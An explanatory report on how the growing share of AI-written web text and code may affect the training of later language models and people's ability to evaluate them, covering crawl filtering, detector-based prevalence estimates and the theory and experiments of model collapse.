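# Whether abundant low-value AI output degrades the training of later models and the human checks on them

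## How could AI output affect later models and the people who judge them?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it copied from the public web. People use these models to write articles, product pages, forum answers and software, and publish a good deal of the result on the web, where developers collect it to train later models. Some of this output is careful work, but some is low-value AI output, meaning text or code that somebody generates cheaply in bulk and publishes with little checking. The everyday word for it is "slop", which was Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025, according to Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025).

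The question of how AI output affects later models arose after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and the share of webpages with signs of AI authorship began to climb, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages had AI-written or AI-edited text by August 2026.

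### From a web page to a model

About once a month, the nonprofit Common Crawl uses a program called CCBot to copy pages from the web, and it gives the copies away free. Its August 2026 crawl took two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them from addresses CCBot had never visited, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). CCBot skips pages whose owners have blocked it in a file named robots.txt, and it gives priority to sites near the centre of the web's network of links. A rabbit breeder's page about weaning may therefore wait a long time to be copied if few other sites link to the breeder's site.

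Common Crawl stores web pages as both raw HTML and plain text. It does not try to sort good pages from bad. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) describes this lack of curation as deliberate and says it is why AI developers train on filtered versions of the archive.

One such version is FineWeb, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and documented step by step in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Software first extracts the main text from each raw page, leaving out the menus. A blocklist removes adult sites. A language classifier keeps the page if it scores at least 0.65 for English, and rules remove repetitive or otherwise poor text. About 36 trillion tokens remained after these steps. A token is the unit in which a model processes text, typically a word or part of one. For example, "rabbit" might be one token and "weanling" two.

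The next step removes near-copies. A program compares documents by their overlapping runs of five words and, when documents are about 75% alike or more, keeps one at random. If a hundred pet-shop sites had copied the breeder's text, one copy would remain from that month's crawl, quite possibly a pet shop's rather than the breeder's. This step left 20 trillion tokens. Further rules removed very short documents and pages of placeholder text, among other things, leaving 15 trillion tokens in the finished dataset.

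Penedo and colleagues used a much stricter quality filter to make a subset called FineWeb-Edu, with a classifier that scores each document for educational value. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later dataset from IBM, the classifier was trained on ratings by a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Documents that score 3 or more make up 1.3 trillion tokens; a threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion. The breeder's page has a fair chance of passing if it explains weaning clearly, but an advertisement for the same rabbits probably does not. None of the steps, from the blocklist to the final score, tests whether a person wrote the page.

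The leading companies publish far less about their filters, but they also take text from web crawls. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected up to May 2026 among the model's sources, and gives a total of more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so a page from that spring could affect a commercial model's answers by autumn.

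### Prediction, loss and the tail

The filtered text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

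A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and most of them get a very small probability at any given point. "Nothing" would be a good way to finish that sentence, but it is less common. Rare continuations like this make up the tail of the distribution. "Tail" also refers to rare facts and styles, such as the breeder's remark about a breed that hardly anyone else keeps.

Training needs a measure of error, which is the loss. For each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

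loss = −ln p(actual next token)

In the toy case, the loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". Developers average the loss over a lot of text, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower that average.

A model can get much worse at predicting rare tokens with little change in its average loss, though. If one token in a hundred is rare, and a newer model gives each of those tokens half the probability that its predecessor did, the loss on the rare tokens rises by 0.69. The average over all tokens rises by only about 0.007, which is easy to miss.

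To write, the program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and starts again. Whoever runs the model can lower a setting called temperature to make likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. Text generated this way contains fewer unusual tokens than the model's original probabilities would produce, which is one reason researchers worry about model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models that learn from earlier models' output.

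Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on example answers, on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and on tasks that a program can check. The preferences may come from people, such as the crowd workers Anthropic hires, or from a model judge, a language model that grades model output. In the recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows, for instance, GPT-4o scores candidate answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the answer with the highest average becomes the preferred one.

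Developers measure the finished model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a common benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 (the answer is 76). A score is more informative when compared with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. If a group of graduates averages 60% on a test and a model gets 75%, the model is above the human baseline, provided the graduates did the work themselves.

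### Origin and quality

Synthetic data is any training data that a model produced. It includes both slop pages that a crawler happens to pick up and material that a developer generates on purpose, which otherwise have little in common. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models to produce text for GPT-6 Astra in languages, tasks and formats where specialised data is scarce. A developer might also have a model write ten thousand programming exercises with solutions, run every solution, and keep only the ones that work, whereas scraped pages get no comparable check.

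European law requires companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market to list scraped web data and synthetic data as different sources, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its disclosure template. But in the form that OpenAI filled in, the synthetic entry covers only data that the provider created or had others create for it. AI text collected by accident remains part of the web data, with no separate line on the form.

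A page's origin (who or what wrote it) doesn't determine its quality (whether it is accurate, clear and worth learning from). Penedo and colleagues found advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text in a slice of the web from 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. Conversely, a medicine leaflet translated by a model could be accurate and clear if a pharmacist corrected it line by line. Many pages also have a mixed origin. Visokay and colleagues count text as AI-generated if a model wrote or revised it, so their count could include both a person's own article that a chatbot tidied and a site full of invented facts.

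AI-text detectors and quality filters aren't interchangeable for cleaning a corpus, because detectors estimate a text's origin and filters estimate its quality. A developer who relied on a detector alone would throw away the pharmacist's leaflet and keep the keyword lists. But if a quality filter judges pages one at a time, a million accurate pages in the same voice could each pass and together crowd out rarer kinds of text.

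### The feedback loop and three claims

Text that language models generate ends up on the web, and later models train on it. Visokay and colleagues infer that earlier models increasingly shape the conventions and style of newer ones.

The loop's strength is a separate question, because every stage weakens it. People choose which outputs to publish and correct some of them. Crawlers miss some pages, and filters drop others. Older writing also remains available. Common Crawl's collection goes back to 2008 and its raw files stay unchanged, so developers can always return to text from before ChatGPT.

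Abundant AI output also affects how people judge models. A crawler may collect a post containing benchmark questions and a chatbot's worked answers. A crowd worker asked for her own opinion may paste in a model's. A volunteer who maintains free software may receive more AI-written code than he has time to review. Discussions of slop often combine these problems with the worry about training, though they lead to three claims that need different evidence.

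The first possible effect is that later models get worse. The best evidence on this would come from training two models that differ only in their data. Penedo and colleagues chose their filters this way, training models of 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on equal amounts of text, with two runs per dataset to reduce the effect of chance. To test AI text, researchers would use it to replace human text in one of the two datasets, then compare the models' loss (prediction error) on human writing that neither has seen, measuring rare words and facts separately. For the result to apply to commercial models, the AI text should resemble what gets through a real filter and make up a realistic share of the data. The record of released models is much weaker evidence. A disappointing model's faults may come from any of a dozen changes its developer made at the same time,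 and a model that improved might have improved more with cleaner data.

A different claim is that scores no longer measure what they appear to measure, which can happen even while a model is improving. Evidence for this would be a gap between two measurements that should agree. For example, a model might do much better on questions that have been on the web for years than on new ones of equal difficulty, a human baseline might drop when participants work in a room without a chatbot, or a model judge might keep preferring answers that experts mark as wrong. Both the size of the gap and how much it varies between models matter. If every model gains ten points from having seen the questions, the scores are too high but the ranking is still right, whereas if one gains twenty and another none, the ranking may be wrong too. Inflated scores could also hide a real decline, so a rising benchmark average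 cannot by itself refute the claim that models get worse.

People may become unable to check the work because they lack the time or because they have lost the skill. A maintainer who has ten hours a week and needs half an hour to review a contribution properly can handle twenty. If sixty arrive, he must leave forty unread or give each one ten minutes, however good he is at the job. People who rely on AI for long enough may also lose the ability to spot its mistakes, even when they have time to look. Submission counts and surveys of tired reviewers show only that the load is heavier. Researchers could get stronger evidence by planting known faults in the material and measuring what share reviewers catch as the volume rises. To test for lost skill, they would need to give reviewers all the time they want and follow the same people over months or years of working with AI.

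## How much of the text and code that models learn from is now written by AI?

Nobody records who or what wrote each web page, so researchers estimate the AI share by running an AI-text detector on a sample of pages and counting how many it flags. Published estimates range from a tenth to a half. Most of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted, such as all pages or only new ones, but some of the figures do conflict.

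### From flagged pages to AI pages

Two of the largest studies used the detector Open Pangram, a small language model trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. It scores each text from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and the researcher chooses the score at which a text counts as AI. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text.

The false-positive rate is the share of human pages that a detector flags, and its sensitivity is the share of AI pages that it flags. The flagged pages are therefore a mixture:

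observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages from July 2026, a figure they published without correcting for detector errors. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must be false positives. If it wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 80% of AI pages, the true share is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 11.4%. If it catches only 60% of AI pages, the true share is about 15%.

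False positives are fairly easy to measure, because people wrote almost everything that crawlers collected before 2022. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021, and it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) judges whole websites instead of single pages, which should make isolated mistakes matter less but wouldn't help with a template that appears on every page of a site. Better detectors may help, since Pangram 4, a commercial product from Open Pangram's developer, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from those years.

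Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a labelled sample of AI pages from the real web. Visokay and colleagues used test collections instead, where Open Pangram detected about 72% of AI-generated text in English but only 36% in other languages. At 36%, each AI page the detector catches represents nearly three that exist, so a small error in the sensitivity changes the estimate a lot.

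### All pages on the web

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from January 2019. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Their statistical model estimates both the detectors' errors and the AI share, then reweights the sample to match each full crawl.

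The estimate of about 24% for August 2026 has a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. Growth has sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then.

The interval probably understates how wrong the figure could be, because the estimate depends mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. The researchers also ran a different kind of detector, Binoculars, on the English pages, but according to their fitted model, it can barely tell AI pages from human ones on the real web. This could be because newer AI text evades Binoculars, or because people wrote some of the text that Open Pangram flags.

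AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. In the most central group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central group, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% did. The two least central groups hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

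The share also varies by domain and language. It is 29.5% on .com sites but only about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, though the second figure pools many languages and the detector is poor at catching AI text outside English.

A developer's choice of pages therefore strongly affects how much AI text ends up in a corpus. Page length also matters, because developers measure training data in tokens. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more contain AI text, against 15.2% of those under 150 words, so AI's share of the tokens may be higher than its share of the pages. But detectors work less well on short text, and the model doesn't adjust their sensitivity for length, so some of this gap may come from short AI pages that the detectors missed.

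The 32.8% for English is hard to reconcile with Pew's 10%. Bestvater and colleagues used the same archive and detector, on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. Missed AI pages can't easily explain the threefold gap, because the detector would have to catch only 28% of AI pages for a true share of 32.8% to show up as 10%, assuming 1% false positives.

Part of the gap may come from short pages, which the study by Visokay and colleagues excludes. About 58% of Common Crawl's pages are long enough for that study. Even if every AI page in Pew's sample were long enough, excluding the short pages would raise the corrected AI share only from 11.4% to about 20%.

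The two teams also set different thresholds. Bestvater and colleagues chose a score of 0.2 to match a commercial detector's results, whereas the 4.5% false-positive rate in the other study suggests a more permissive setting, which would also catch more lightly edited pages. Pew also used Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, which can include menus and footers that dilute the signs of AI. A combination of these differences seems the most likely explanation, and running both methods on the same pages would show whether it is correct.

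The studies agree much more about the pattern of AI text than about its amount. In Pew's data too, .com pages have far more AI text than .edu or .gov pages, and the rise is getting faster. The flagged share of .com pages went from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 6.6% in the second half and 9.4% in 2026. The rise is more certain than the amount, although a fault in Open Pangram could affect both studies.

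### New pages and the plateau

Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, so the AI share of all pages is well below the share of new ones. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated the share of new pages using the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of websites. They drew 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025, took the oldest copy of each page and kept the English ones. Then they ran a commercial detector, Pangram v3, on each page's longest paragraph. By the first half of 2025, it classified as much as 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, though this figure isn't corrected for detector error.

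Pew also arrived at 35% for pages in its July 2026 sample dated after ChatGPT's release. The match is weak corroboration because Pew's figure pools more than three and a half years of publishing, including the early months when AI text was rare, while the other figure describes new sites in 2025. Also, only 10% to 15% of pages in Pew's samples carry a date, and they are probably not typical of the rest.

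The highest figure is for articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl. Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if most of it appeared to be, and averaged the results of three detectors. The AI-generated share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release. It was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later.

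Companies publish articles in bulk to attract search traffic, which may explain why the share is higher here than for new sites in general. Graphite's detectors missed fewer than 2% of AI-written test articles on average, but the test articles were unedited model output. AI drafts that a person has edited are probably harder to detect.

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* treats the flat AI share of new articles as a sign that the feared takeover hasn't happened. That may be right for new articles, but the AI share of the whole web can keep rising even while the AI share of new pages stays flat. Suppose an archive has 1,000 pages, 100 of them AI-written, and gains 200 pages a year, half of them AI-written. Its AI share rises from 10% to 16.7% after one year, 21.4% after two, and 25% after three.

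The yearly gains in this example shrink, though, from 6.7 points to 4.8 and then 3.6, whereas Visokay and colleagues found growing gains. A plateau in the AI share of new pages can't explain that growth by itself. People may be publishing more pages every year, or using AI to revise old ones. The AI share may also still be rising on pages that aren't articles, such as those of shops and small firms, which Graphite's sample leaves out. None of the studies distinguishes between these possibilities, so the plateau and the acceleration are only partly reconciled.

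### What the AI text is like

The effect on later models also depends on how AI text differs from what people write. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about this and found support for two.

AI-written pages are more similar to each other in meaning than other pages are. The researchers used software to turn each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists in pairs. On a scale where 1 means identical, AI pages averaged 0.070 and other pages 0.053, a difference of 33%, though most pairs in both groups have little in common. AI pages are also more positive in tone, with an average positivity score of 0.70 against 0.34 for other pages. In months with more AI text, pages tended to be more similar to each other (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive (0.56).

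The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and crowd workers looked for evidence for or against them. The share of claims the workers refuted didn't rise with the share of AI text (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). The researchers also found no significant decline in links to other sites and no sign of padding.

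These results are weak evidence that AI pages are as accurate as human ones. With only 33 monthly samples, the test could easily miss a modest effect. Also, a claim counted as an error only if a crowd worker found evidence against it, so an invented detail about an obscure subject might well be labelled "not enough evidence".

The study found no significant link between AI text and a more uniform writing style (0.24, with a p-value of 0.17), although 83% of US adults in an accompanying survey leaned towards the view that individual styles are giving way to a uniform voice. The researchers used a crude measure of style, the number of three-letter sequences that two texts share. Bestvater and colleagues counted particular habits on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and 2026, the use of em dashes about doubled, and sentences of the type "it's not just X, it's Y" became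 nearly three times as common.

The similarity in meaning is probably the most important of these results for training, because a filter that checks pages one at a time would not detect it.

### Code

Code needs its own detectors. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) built one for Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. Most of their human examples were from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. They had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description, so that every human example had an AI counterpart. Given one human function and one AI function, the detector rates the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

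*Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that US developers contributed to GitHub, a code-sharing site, at the end of 2024. An earlier version of the paper puts the share at 24% for Germany and 12% for China. All three figures cover only public Python code.

They also predate most use of coding agents, which spread during 2025. An agent takes a description of a task, then edits files and runs tests until it judges the work finished. Agents often leave traces, such as a file of instructions named AGENTS.md or a line naming the agent as co-author of a commit (a saved set of changes). Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for such traces. They estimate that 22% to 29% of projects had adopted agents by February 2026, and 32% to 38% by the end of May. These figures measure the share of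 projects rather than the share of code, so a project where an agent once fixed a typo counts the same as one where agents write everything.

Declared AI use is much rarer when measured by commit. Across 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most widely used open-source packages, 2.9% of commits in the year to July 2026 carried an explicit AI marker. The monthly rate rose from 0.5% in August 2025 to 5.3% in July 2026.

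Such counts are minimums because they miss AI use that leaves no trace. Robbes and colleagues point out that users can turn off the traces an agent leaves by changing its settings. Older tools that complete a line or block as the developer types leave no explicit trace, and neither does code pasted from a chatbot. The missing use also makes the trend hard to interpret. Much of the jump in early 2026 came from co-author lines naming one tool, Claude Code, so some of it may be developers moving from tools that leave no trace to one that does.

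However, the floor applies to commits with some AI involvement, not to the amount of code AI wrote. A marker doesn't show how much of the commit came from the model, and a commit may change one line or ten thousand.

### What reaches the training corpora

Developers filter web pages before training models on them, but some machine-written text got through long before ChatGPT. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found significant amounts of it, including machine translations, in C4, a widely used training corpus, and predicted that the proportion would grow.

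Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, looked for more recent AI text in FineWeb and in Nemotron-CC, another filtered corpus made from Common Crawl. They excluded the synthetic data that Nemotron-CC's developers had added. They used a detector called Desklib to estimate the probability that AI wrote each document, then averaged the estimates by year. The average was flat until ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. The frequency of four telltale expressions, including "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model", followed the same pattern.

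FineWeb's average educational score hardly changed from year to year. AI text is evidently passing a filter that selects for educational value.

The result establishes a rise but not its size, because it is an average probability rather than a share of documents, and the detector's error rates on these corpora are unknown. We can make a rough guess from the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues found, which imply that about 4% of web pages had AI text in mid-2023, 8% in mid-2024 and 15% in mid-2025. Suppose a corpus takes equal amounts of text from every year from 2013 to 2025, and its filters remove AI and human pages at the same rate. If we count the years before 2023 as zero, about 2% of its pages would contain AI text.

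On the same assumptions, a corpus drawn only from the August 2026 crawl would be 24% AI text. Developers who want their models to know about recent events have to use recent pages, so their training data will contain a much larger share of AI text unless their filters remove it.

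## Why does a model trained on another model's output lose information?

Models now train partly on AI text. The possible effects are easiest to see when a model trains on nothing else. Researchers train a first model on human writing, have it generate a dataset, train a second model on that dataset alone, and repeat the process. This is called replacement, because each dataset replaces the one before. Commercial developers don't work this way, but the same mechanisms can operate more weakly in data that mixes human and AI text.

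The second model learns about human writing only from the first model's output. Its training cannot restore a fact that is missing from that output or distinguish an invented fact from a real one.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the tail of the original data distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has much less variety. The two stages can be very far apart in time, so a warning about "collapse" is unclear unless it specifies the stage.

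Shumailov and colleagues trace both stages to three kinds of error, which can build up over the generations:

- **Finite samples.** A dataset of any limited size leaves out some rare things by chance. This is the main source of error, and it shrinks as the sample grows.
- **Limited model families.** A model may be unable to represent the data. A single bell curve can't match data with two humps, for example, even with unlimited samples. Taken alone, this error occurs only once, because the second bell curve can match the first one perfectly.
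- **Imperfect training.** The training procedure may favour some solutions over others, so the model misses the best fit even when it could represent it and has unlimited data.

### How a rare word disappears

Suppose that a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and that the first model has learned this frequency exactly. The model generates 1,000 words. The expected number of appearances is 1, but the chance that the word doesn't appear at all is

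(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If a word is missing from the first model's output, a second model that estimates probabilities by counting will give it a probability of zero. The second model will never generate the word, and neither will any of its successors.

The word also has about a 26% chance of appearing twice or more, in which case the second model will overestimate its frequency. Across many repetitions, the average frequency stays at 1 in 1,000. Words still disappear, because a frequency can recover from any value except zero. If the chain runs for long enough, only one word will be left, and the chance that it is this word equals the word's original frequency, 1 in 1,000.

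How long does this take? Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that a word with λ appearances in the original data survives k generations with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−λ/k)

The time it takes to lose a word is therefore roughly proportional to how often it appeared at the start. A more exact formula gives these chances for rare words in a large dataset.

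| Appearances in the original data | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

The proof covers models that treat each word separately. Suresh and colleagues also tested n-gram models, which predict a word from the few before it. They started from a collection of Wikipedia text and produced a million tokens in each generation. The number of surviving words stayed close to the prediction.

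Unlike counting models, neural networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word could come back. But a lost fact, such as which breed of rabbit tolerates damp, is a particular combination of words, and a model that generates the right combination by accident will also generate many wrong ones.

### How a bell curve narrows

The second standard example uses a quantity instead of a word. Suppose rabbits' weights follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that a mean and a variance (a measure of spread) describe completely. A program fits a bell curve to the weights of 100 rabbits and uses it to generate 100 imaginary weights. The next program fits a new curve to those imaginary weights and generates 100 more, and so on.

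The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve under which the observed weights are most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample's mean always lies in the middle of that sample, so these distances come out slightly too small. With n measurements, the estimate averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance, or 99% when n is 100. Over k generations the losses multiply:

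average variance after k generations = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

After 100 generations of 100 rabbits, an average of 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original variance remains. Most chains keep less, because a few keep much more by chance and raise the average. The median chain keeps only about 13%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the average variance at 100% forever, but individual chains still collapse. Random ups and downs reduce the variance even when they balance on average. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the variance (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). Even with the correction, the median chain keeps only about 36% after 100 generations.

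The mean also drifts, because each sample's average is slightly off and the next generation inherits the error. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, with a fixed sample size and the corrected estimate, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), they calculated that the sample size would have to grow faster than linearly over the generations to keep this distance finite. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) likewise found that collapse occurs in bell curves and in linear regression (fitting straight lines) unless the data grow fast enough or older data stay in use.

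Late collapse is very slow when samples are large, however. Suresh and colleagues proved that the chance of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) still exceeding a value ε after k generations is at most

(original standard deviation / ε) × exp(−k / (4n − 1))

By this formula, a chain with 100 samples per generation has at least a 95% chance of losing nine-tenths of its standard deviation within about 2,100 generations. With a million samples per generation, the figure is about 21 million generations. These are upper limits, and the typical time is perhaps a fifth as long. Even so, with a million samples and a new model every month, the loss would take hundreds of thousands of years.

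Finite sampling alone thus gives little reason to expect commercial models to end up producing nonsense, but it can erase rare data. Something that appears once in the data has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, however large the dataset.

### Favouring likely words

People usually choose settings that make a model pick likely words more often than its own probabilities would, because the results read better. This removes rare words much faster than chance does when a model generates text in proportion to its probabilities.

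One common setting is top-p sampling. The program ranks the possible next tokens, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a p of 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your" but discards "that", which had an 8% chance. The word disappears from this position in one generation, however large the sample.

A low temperature removes no word, but its effect builds up over the generations. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares every probability and rescales the results so they add to 1. Suppose each model in a chain learns its predecessor's output perfectly, from unlimited data, and generates its own text at the same temperature. After three generations, the share of "all" has risen from 44% to 91%, and the share of "that" has fallen from 8% to about one in a million.

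Image generators have similar settings. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, describe them all with a single number, λ, which is 1 for unbiased sampling and smaller when the user favours typical images. This λ is unrelated to the one used above to count words. For a bell curve, each generation multiplies the variance by λ, on average. With a λ of 0.7, less than 3% of the variance remains on average after ten generations, again regardless of sample size. With unbiased samples of 100 and maximum likelihood, about 90% would remain.

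### What a missing tail does to scaling

Much of the progress in language models has come from scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the amount of data, computing power or parameters used to train it. Error typically falls as a power of the amount of data. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out how this relationship changes when the data have lost their tail.

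They begin with a very simple learner that answers correctly about anything it has seen and fails on everything else. The items it has to learn follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the item at rank i is proportional to i^(−β). Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, with a few very common words and a great many rare ones. After T examples from the true distribution, the learner's error is proportional to

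T^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β

If β is 1.5, then c is one-third, and halving the error takes eight times as much data. The learner keeps improving because a larger sample contains more of the rare items.

Now suppose that the examples come from a model that generates only the k most common items. The error becomes roughly

T^(−c) + k^(−(β − 1))

The second term doesn't depend on T, so past a certain point more data makes no difference. If the model generates only the 1,000 most common items and β is 1.5, the curve flattens at around 32,000 examples. The learner would still fail on item 1,001 after a billion more.

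The generating model omits rare items even without top-p sampling, because it learned from a finite dataset. Dohmatob and colleagues estimate that a model trained on T₀ examples reproduces about the T₀^(1/β) most common items, or roughly 10,000 items for a million examples when β = 1.5. However much text the model generates, a second model trained on that text will do little better than one trained on the original million examples.

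They find that the second term grows in proportion to the number of generations, which is probably too pessimistic for this simple learner. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, 100 generations of unbiased sampling lose about as many items as a single sample one-fiftieth the size. With β at 1.5, this makes the error nearly four times as large, rather than the 100 times that proportional growth would give. Top-p sampling or a low temperature could still make the decline much steeper.

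Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the theory on neural networks. In one test, networks learned to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, a task that suits the test because large divisors are rare. About 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, and only 0.6% have one of 10. The network trained on correct answers learned new divisors in sudden bursts. Networks trained on another network's answers failed to learn some of those divisors, and their improvement tapered off as the theory predicts.

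The team then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta, on about 2.2 million passages of Wikipedia text. The model read the first 96 tokens of each passage and wrote the next 32, with top-p and temperature set to 0.9, and its continuations became the next round's training data. The first synthetic dataset was still useful for training, though less so than the original, and the second was much less useful. Because these sampling settings are common, this is better evidence about ordinary practice than the four-word example at a temperature of 0.5, although the later rounds still used no fresh text.

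### The founding experiments

The experiment that made model collapse widely known used OPT-125m, a Meta model with only 125 million parameters. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, split into blocks of 64 tokens. For each block, the model generated the next 64 tokens, which gave a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset, continued for nine generations, and ran the whole experiment five times.

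They measured the results in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the human-written test text before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real data. Training on generated data left perplexity 20 to 28 points higher than that. *Study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*, a summary of the research, reports a perplexity of 53 for the ninth generation, which corresponds to a rise in loss from about 3.5 to 4.0. That is a large decline in performance, but the ninth model still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

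In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. These models also made ten passes through their data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference between the two versions.

Over successive generations, more of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, as we would expect if the tail of the distribution were disappearing. But later generations also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of revival architecture, while the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

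Part of this repetition may come from how the text was generated. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which favours likely words because it keeps only the five most probable partial continuations at each step. They tried penalising repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity. Their experiment shows that the whole procedure degrades a small model, but it doesn't separate the effect of finite samples from that of beam search. It also involved only fine-tuning, because the team decided against training models from scratch given the energy it would use. They did train much simpler systems from scratch in the 2023 version. By the 20th generation, a small image model trained on handwritten digits was producing what looked like a blend of all the digits.

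Alemohammad and colleagues trained two larger image generators from scratch at every generation. The first StyleGAN2 model trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, and the first diffusion model trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. Each later model trained on the same number of images made by its predecessor.

Quality here is the share of generated images that closely resemble real ones, and diversity is the share of real images that closely resemble generated ones. With unbiased sampling, both declined. A faint cross-hatched pattern appeared on the faces and grew stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. The cross-hatching may come from StyleGAN2's design. If so, it is an example of a model's own flaws building up, which the loss of rare items can't explain.

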